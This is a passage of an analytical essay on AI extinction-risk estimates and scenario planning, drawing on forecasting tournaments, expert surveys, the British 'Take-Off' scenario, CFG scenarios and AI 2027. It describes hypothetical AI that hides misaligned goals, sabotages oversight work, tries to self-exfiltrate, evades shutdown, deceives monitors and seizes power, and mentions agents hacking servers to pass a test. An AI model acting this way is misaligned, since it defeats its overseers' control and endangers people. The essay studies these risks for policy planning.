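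The superforecasters were less accurate than the experts on AI but more accurate on green technology, where both groups expected faster progress than occurred. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. A general tendency among superforecasters to expect slow change would explain both results.

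Whether the superforecasters' estimate of extinction was also too low depends on how they reached it. Suppose a forecaster saw a 25 percent chance of dangerously capable AI by 2100, and a 2 percent chance that such AI would kill everyone. Their estimate of extinction would be 0.5 percent. If the progress since 2022 convinced them that such AI was certain to arrive by 2100, their estimate would rise to 2 percent. It would go higher only if they also changed their mind about what the AI would do. A forecaster who already expected dangerous AI well before 2100 would have no reason to change their estimate.

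So the error is a reason to raise the low estimates that were based on expectations of slow progress, though the results don't show by how much. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their views on long-term risks, so the error doesn't help us decide which group to trust about extinction. More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1 percent chance and the experts 9 percent.

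### The case against using the numbers

Before these results came out, Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should ignore such estimates. Their argument starts from the ways a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic.

One way to estimate the probability of AI catastrophe is to count similar cases. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but nobody has built a superintelligence. People have suggested comparing AI to the extinction of animals, the industrial revolution or accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't use any of these to predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

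Even a long record of past events may not help much in estimating the chance of extinction. Researchers have compiled data on more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, and the death tolls follow a clear statistical pattern. titotal extended that pattern to the whole human population and got a 3-in-a-billion chance of extinction from terrorism in the next 50 years, but he advises readers not to take the figure seriously. The attacks in the data differ in size by a factor of about a thousand, and extending the pattern to the whole population means going about ten million times further.

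Other writers compare AI to conquerors. Francisco Pizarro overthrew the Inca Empire with a few hundred soldiers, exploiting a civil war and the effects of disease, and the East India Company began as a trading firm and later ruled much of India. These cases are good evidence that a small force with some advantages can take over a much larger society. But people who collect them look for conquests that succeeded, so we can't use the list to estimate how often such attempts fail, let alone how often AI would make one.

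A forecaster without similar cases might still have a reliable theory. Scientists can work out the odds of an asteroid strike and, using data from nuclear tests, how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin the world's harvests. A forecast of AI catastrophe depends on how technology progresses and how governments respond, and nobody has a tested theory of either.

That leaves the forecaster's own judgement. We trust a doctor's judgement partly because of the doctor's record, so perhaps we could trust the forecaster with the best record. Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show why this may not work for rare events. Forecaster F knows the true probability of every event and reports it. Forecaster G does the same but never reports less than 1 percent, so G exaggerates every smaller risk. Each answers a different set of questions, with true probabilities spread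 evenly between 0 and 100 percent.

The logarithmic rule, a common way of scoring forecasts, gives a forecaster the logarithm of the probability they assigned to what actually happened. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.1 percent, and forecaster F gives it 0.1 percent while forecaster G gives it 1 percent. F scores about 0.009 more than G if the event doesn't happen and 2.3 less if it does, which puts F ahead by only 0.007 on average. Only one question in a hundred concerns an event this rare, and luck typically shifts the score on a question by about 0.3, so it would take roughly a hundred million forecasts to show with confidence that F is better. Under the Brier rule, which is based on squared errors, it would take about a trillion.

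These numbers are so large partly because most of the questions are about ordinary events. A test made up only of rare events would expose some exaggeration much sooner. If 300 unrelated events each have a 1 percent chance of happening, there is only about a 5 percent chance that none of them will happen, so if none did, that would be evidence that the estimates were too high. But forecasters who did well on 300 unlikely storms and bankruptcies might still be poor judges of superintelligence, so the lack of comparable cases is a more basic problem than the scoring rule.

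Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI could transform the world are more likely to go into AI research, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, a forecaster who gives an event no chance gets an infinite penalty if it happens, which encourages unsure forecasters to estimate high. Modesty can also raise estimates. titotal imagines a man who knows nothing about volcanoes and thinks it would be arrogant to be 99 percent sure that Yellowstone will not have a giant eruption in the next 50 years, so he says 5 percent. That is about 700 times higher than the best scientific estimate, which is about 1 in 14,000.

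Geologists can show when someone has misjudged the risk of an eruption at Yellowstone. Nobody can do that for a 5 percent estimate of extinction from AI, so biases in such estimates are a reason to doubt the number but don't show how to correct it.

### What a stated probability is good for

Molly Hickman, who had worked for the Forecasting Research Institute and then for the prediction site Metaculus, replied that people who refuse to give probabilities still make forecasts, but in words. Calling a risk "negligible" is a forecast, and so is saying that limits on AI would make things worse. Readers interpret such words very differently, which makes it hard to tell whether two people disagree or to hold either to what they said.

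Stating probabilities also helps people see how others respond to evidence. Hickman imagines two people who disagree about AI but agree that they would worry more if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day. One gives such an attack a 1 percent chance, the other 80 percent. If it happens, the first person should change their mind a lot and the second only a little, because the second expected it. If they write down these numbers beforehand, each can check whether the other has responded honestly.

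She also points to the months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Commentators published confident headlines that it would not happen, while the combined probability of an invasion on Metaculus rose from 34 percent in mid-December 2021 to 70 percent on 11 February 2022, two weeks before it began.

This is a good defence of forecasting in general, and of forecasts about particular steps on the way to catastrophe. It is a weaker defence of p(doom) itself, because the question about Ukraine had an answer within weeks, whereas nobody would survive to score a correct forecast of extinction. Hickman hoped that people who kept predicting AI progress correctly would also understand the risks better. The tournament's first results, published after she wrote, show no sign of that so far.

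Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reject restrictions on AI development, which they think are likely to increase the danger, and to choose policies that would help even if the danger were negligible. The strongest objection to this advice comes from a commenter on their essay, who points out that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it, and that policies should also make sense if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor do say that people who want to restrict others' freedom have the burden of proof, which is a reasonable political principle but not evidence that the risk is low.

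Another commenter points out that p(doom) combines the danger with people's expected response to it. If astronomers found a large asteroid heading for Earth, the chance of extinction might be small because governments would probably try to deflect it, but they would still need to deflect it. An expert might likewise give a low figure for AI because they expect strict regulation, and a politician might then cite that figure as a reason not to regulate.

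### What experts say now

In a 2023 survey of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts, half of the respondents gave at least a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich refused to take part because he thought many of the questions assumed the danger was real, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

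For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues used the Delphi method, a more careful procedure in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025. For each of 24 risks in their own areas of expertise, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years.

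On average, the experts gave misalignment, one of the risks, about a 17 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as they were. The figure fell to 9 percent if companies and governments took practical, cost-effective precautions. The experts could imagine whatever precautions they liked, so the difference is only a rough sign of how much they think precautions would help.

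"Catastrophic" here meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A cyberattack could cause losses that large without killing anyone, so the 17 percent is not an estimate of extinction. In earlier forecasting tournaments, which counted an event as a catastrophe only if it killed about 800 million people, estimates for 2030 were between 0.01 and 0.35 percent. The panel may also have been unusually worried, because some members had put themselves forward and only a fifth of the people the researchers could track from invitation to survey took part. Saeri and colleagues warn that the panel's members are specialists in AI risk, not forecasters with a record of accuracy.

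*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports on a new panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in May and June 2026. Experts and superforecasters both thought it more likely than not that AI would cause a major harmful event by 2050. By November, more than half of the AI researchers in another survey wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). These surveys are good evidence that concern is widespread among people who know the technology. They do not make the probability of extinction any easier to measure, because there is no comparable case on which to base an estimate, however many experts are surveyed.

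### When the number matters

Suppose a precaution would reduce the risk of human extinction by a tenth, whatever that risk is. Suppose also that governments count only the roughly 8 billion people alive now and will spend up to $1 million for each life they can expect to save.

| Chance of extinction without the precaution | Lives saved on average | Most it is worth spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 80,000 | $80 billion |
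| 0.38% (median superforecaster) | 3 million | $3 trillion |
| 3% (median AI expert) | 24 million | $24 trillion |
| 10% | 80 million | $80 trillion |

A $10 billion programme to test and monitor AI systems is worth the money in every row, so people who disagree about the risk by a factor of a thousand can still agree to pay for it. A long halt to AI development that costs $10 trillion is worth it only if the risk is above 1.25 percent. The superforecasters' median is below that threshold and the AI experts' median is above it, so whether the halt is worth it depends on which estimate is used.

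A government could also set a limit on the risk it will accept and ask only whether the risk from AI exceeds it. Saeri and colleagues say that many risk management frameworks would call a 10 percent chance of catastrophe over five years intolerable. Before the loss-of-control incidents of 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, surveyed 111 people who work on national security. According to the institute's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, 61 percent thought the chance of an AI catastrophe had already reached or passed the level at which they would stop pushing to keep the United States in the lead. Respondents could give this answer without agreeing on a probability, although each still needed a rough idea of one.

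The effect of a precaution can matter as much as the size of the risk. If the $10 trillion halt cut the risk by half instead of a tenth, it would be worthwhile at any risk above 0.25 percent, which both medians exceed. If it cut the risk by only a hundredth, even a 10 percent chance of extinction would not justify it. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restrictions would increase the danger, and a halt raised it by, say, a tenth, the halt would do more harm the higher the initial risk was.

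## Planning with scenarios instead of predictions

A government can prepare for AI without settling how likely a catastrophe is. In *scenario planning*, it describes several possible futures and looks for a plan that would turn out tolerably well in all of them. Planners use the method under *deep uncertainty*, when people know neither the probabilities nor the full range of outcomes. Superintelligence is an example, because there are no past cases to learn from and the outcome may be one nobody has thought of.

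The French government, the RAND Corporation and the US military began using scenario planning in the 1950s (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty*, 2026). Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, wrote scenarios of how a nuclear war might begin and unfold, because no two nuclear powers had fought one. In the early 1970s Pierre Wack and his colleagues at Shell asked managers to imagine oil-producing countries forcing up prices, which most of the industry did not expect. The price of oil roughly quadrupled in the crisis that began in 1973, and Shell's example helped the method spread to other companies.

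### How planners build a set of scenarios

The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) updates a set of scenarios that the office built in 2023 with more than 70 experts. The team first chose five factors that were both very important to the future of AI and very uncertain. For each factor, they described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030, which gave 32 combinations. They discarded combinations that were implausible or whose outcomes did not fit together, which left 13. Experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative, and the team wrote each one up as a story.

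The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of factors. The research group Convergence Analysis describes a study with 14 factors and more than 15 million combinations. Nobody could test a plan against that many, so the researchers used a computer to find the four combinations that best captured clusters of expert forecasts.

The 2026 edition of the British scenarios has six factors: how capable AI becomes, how widely companies and countries share in it, how secure it is, how much people use it, how far it replaces workers, and how well countries cooperate. Security includes whether AI stays under human control. The office scores each factor from 1 to 5:

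| Scenario | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The scores are relative to what the office considers plausible for 2030, so even a 1 for capability means AI substantially better than in mid-2026. In both scenarios with that score, progress slows only after 2028, so fast progress before then does not rule them out. Slow progress does not guarantee safety either, since in Open Frontier people occasionally lose control of AI systems that then gather resources and evade shutdown.

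The office does not assign likelihoods to the scenarios. It also assumes the British government does nothing new about AI, so departments can add their own policies and ask what would change.

### What happens in Take-Off

In Take-Off, AI systems automate AI research and improve rapidly as a result. From 2029, the leading systems outperform experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. The leading American companies have merged into a partnership with the US government, China is close behind, and the race between the two countries is as tense as the Cold War.

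In one scenario, the leading system acquired goals of resisting human control and gaining influence during training, and its operators did not notice. People rushing to win the race dismissed safety concerns and gave it control of critical systems. It secretly sabotages work that could limit its autonomy. A leaked memo suggests it tried to copy itself to an outside server, but each incident looks isolated and each fix appears to work. People still sign off on the most important decisions, but they almost always approve recommendations they struggle to understand.

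In this scenario, no catastrophe has happened by 2030. Looking ahead to 2040, the Government Office for Science says AI systems could use cyberattacks, dangerous science or their influence over powerful people to keep or extend their power. It says this could pose an existential threat in the most extreme case.

The scenario therefore assumes much of what people dispute about AI: that training produces aims that clash with human interests, that advances in AI research speed up further research, and that competition leads people to hand over critical systems before they can check what the AI is pursuing. The office can reasonably assume all this without proving it because a scenario only has to be plausible, but the scenario is not evidence that any of it will happen.

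The five scenarios also don't include one in which AI takes off while people keep it under control. Capability reaches 5 only in the scenario where security and cooperation are both at 1. A department that used only this set might therefore assume that extremely capable AI and loss of control always go together.

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, avoided this in *The future of AI*, a set of five scenarios published in July 2025. The scenarios are called Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms race and Take-off, and each has a list of assumptions and two endings. In Take-off, AI systems run entire organisations by 2030, and people's role is mostly to approve what the systems recommend. In one ending, the systems continue to act broadly in line with human welfare, and people grow rich but have less and less say. In the other, most of the systems turn out to have only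 pretended to share their developers' aims. Bird-sized drones kill dozens of leaders, and the AI systems, which have conflicting goals, agree to build a common successor. By 2196, the remaining 220 million people live in comfortable zones they are not allowed to leave.

### Testing a plan for robustness

To test a plan, officials ask how it would work in each scenario, where it would fail and what they would need to change. They often do this in discussion, but invented numbers make the reasoning easier to follow. Suppose a government can make no preparations, monitor AI and give itself emergency powers, or join an international halt. The table gives the loss from each plan in three futures:

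| Plan | Slow progress | Continued progress | Take-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preparation | 0 | 10 | 100 |
| Monitoring and emergency powers | 5 | 5 | 40 |
| Halt | 40 | 40 | 10 |

No plan is best in every future. One way to choose is to compare *regrets*. A plan's regret in a given future is its loss minus the loss of the best plan for that future. In a take-off, the halt is best, with a loss of 10, so the regret is 100 − 10 = 90 for no preparation and 40 − 10 = 30 for monitoring. If progress is slow, the halt loses 40 and no preparation loses nothing, so the halt's regret is 40.

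The largest regret is 90 for no preparation, 30 for monitoring and 40 for the halt. A government that wants to minimize its largest regret should therefore choose monitoring.

If monitoring works less well in a take-off, and the loss there is 60 instead of 40, monitoring's largest regret rises to 50 and the halt does best. The choice therefore depends on how well monitoring would work in the worst future. The British Take-Off scenario is discouraging here, because the AI in it deceives the people who monitor it.

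This rule does not use probabilities. Suppose that slow progress and continued progress are equally likely. With the original losses, monitoring has the lowest average loss if the chance of a take-off is above zero and below about 54 percent. The best plan is therefore the same whether someone puts the chance at 1 percent or 50 percent. If the loss from monitoring in a take-off is 60, the upper limit falls to about 41 percent. Someone who is confident that the chance is 10 percent should still choose monitoring, although the regret rule selects the halt.

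Convergence Analysis recommends using scenarios alongside forecasting. An ideal plan would work in every scenario, but most plans work only in some, so people still have to judge which scenarios are more likely. The scenarios help them identify which questions are worth forecasting.

### One detailed story: *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) takes a very different approach. It tells a single story in which AI automates programming and then AI research, leading to superintelligence during 2027. The story has two endings, a "slowdown" and a "race", but its aim was predictive accuracy, not a range of futures to plan for. Eli Lifland, one of the writers, said in the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that there had been no good attempts at a scenario that played events all the way through.

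People can check a story this specific against events. Lifland and Kokotajlo reported in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, and they later raised this estimate to about 75 percent. In the story, AI scored 85 percent on a programming test by mid-2025, when the best real score was 74.5 percent. OpenAI's revenue, however, grew slightly faster than predicted. Events could hardly prove the British scenarios wrong, because the office expects the real future to include elements of all five.

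The title of *AI 2027* also caused confusion. When it came out, its writers considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, but their medians, the dates by which they gave AGI even odds of arriving, were later. For example, someone who gives AGI a 20 percent chance of arriving in 2027, 15 percent in 2028, 12 percent in 2029 and 10 percent in 2030 thinks 2027 is the most likely year but reaches even odds only in 2030. When the writers published new medians, several newspapers compared them with the old most likely year, which made the change look larger than it was. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* corrects this.

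Their forecasts then moved earlier in 2026. In April, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). The group's forecasts moved slightly earlier again in August (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

The revision of 10 November was much larger. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. By this they mean AI that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo had the earliest forecast, with a 50 percent chance of such AI arriving before 2029. The update also gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be better than top experts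 at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Their main reason was METR's study of Anthropic. METR estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and guessed that AI now accounted for about 80 percent of the extra speed. AI alone would then have made progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). This estimate is uncertain. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, says different assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also concluded that growth in training compute did not explain the change, but the supporting evidence is among the parts Anthropic redacted.

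Even under the most aggressive version of the group's own model, an AI-driven speed-up of at least 1.7 by November had less than a 4 percent chance. Such a surprising result is a reason to doubt the model and to check the measurement. Lifland and colleagues looked for what was wrong with the model but could not reach strong conclusions.

A government that had tied its plans to this group's dates would have had to change those plans repeatedly in 2026, which is a good reason to plan for several futures. But the revision also suggests that the British set of scenarios is too narrow. In its fastest scenario, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029. Five months after the office published that scenario, a group of forecasters thought there was a roughly even chance of this happening before 2028.

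### The case against scenarios

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that people often judge a detailed story more probable than a simpler one, although adding a detail can never make a story more probable. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80 percent chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has about an 11 percent chance. CFG's ending with the drones has at least ten steps, and some of them seem much less than 80 percent likely.

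Planners can reply that a plan can help even if parts of its story don't come true. For example, keeping AI from controlling weapons without supervision would help in many futures without bird-sized drones. Reading several contrasting stories should also make people less likely to fall for one of them, but only if they take the others seriously.

Another objection is that choosing scenarios involves hidden judgements of probability. If the government in the example leaves out the take-off, making no preparation ties with monitoring, each with a largest regret of 5. So the case for preparing depends on whether whoever chose the scenarios thought a take-off likely enough to include. The British health department assumed that AI would be highly capable, so it used only three of the office's five scenarios and left out the two in which progress slows.

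Scenario planners also leave out some futures for reasons other than probability, which may mislead readers about how likely those futures are. CFG started from nine yes-or-no factors, which give 512 combinations. It left out futures in which powerful AI models are freely available but nobody misuses them on a large scale, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more for policy. Someone who reads only the finished stories might conclude that free availability always leads to disaster. But CFG published this choice and its reasons, so readers can dispute them more easily than they could a bare percentage.

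The objection I find hardest to answer by better labelling is that anyone can write a scenario for any fear.

Adding a more frightening future to the table can change which option does best. Suppose a critic adds a fourth future, in which AI stays harmless but a government uses the powers it took for monitoring or for the halt to end democracy. The loss is 100 under either plan and 0 with no preparation. The largest regret is now 90 for no preparation and 100 for each plan, so no preparation does best.

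Planners therefore need a reason to include a scenario beyond somebody being able to imagine it. Both these fears have some support, since AI agents have broken into a company's servers to pass a test and governments have abused emergency powers. But a government can also improve the plan. If the emergency powers expired after a year unless parliament renewed them, the loss in the fourth future might be much smaller.

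Planning can also replace action. Chermack and colleagues describe a study of 24 large Australian companies' reports on climate scenarios. It found that many companies treated the work as a "box-ticking" exercise, and only some had made concrete changes to their investments, business models or risk management. A government could likewise hold workshops about Take-Off for years without hiring anyone to monitor AI.

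Scenarios can change an organisation slowly, however. In 2006, leaders at NASA's Johnson Space Center rejected scenarios in which private companies and other countries played a larger part in human spaceflight, and wrote their own based on their usual assumptions. Yet discussion of the rejected ideas later contributed to partnerships with industry and a new post of chief technologist. This account comes from a study led by a NASA insider, so it is weak evidence that scenarios usually have such effects. If AI takes off within a few years, a government may not have time to change its mind this slowly.

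### When to drop a scenario

People can plan for a future without believing it will happen, as long as evidence could still change the plan. They need to state their assumptions so that others can check each one. CFG lists its assumptions at the start of each scenario. In the Take-off scenario, for example, it assumes that governments back their leading AI companies and that developers postpone work on control.

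Planners also need warning signs. The Government Office for Science tells departments to ask how they would know that one of the futures was approaching and what they would need to measure. For the Take-Off scenario, they could track how much of AI research still needs people, how fast models are improving, and which critical systems AI can operate without approval.

Another plan is to monitor now and halt at the first clear warning sign of a take-off. If this plan's losses were 5, 10 and 20 in the original three futures, its largest regret would be 10, lower than that of any plan in the table. But the sign would have to come early enough, and governments would have to be ready to act on it. Otherwise the plan would be little better than monitoring alone.

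Finally, planners should decide in advance what would make them drop a scenario. They could agree to drop a scenario with a take-off in 2029 if, at the end of 2028, progress has slowed and AI companies still depend on people for most research decisions. Anyone who then proposed a take-off in 2032 would have to give new reasons, so that planners could not keep postponing the date without explanation.

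Conditions for dropping Take-Off are hard to set because its AI hides its aims, so a believer could treat every reassuring test as more proof of deception. They should therefore depend mainly on facts an AI could not easily hide, such as whether people can still run the power grid without it.
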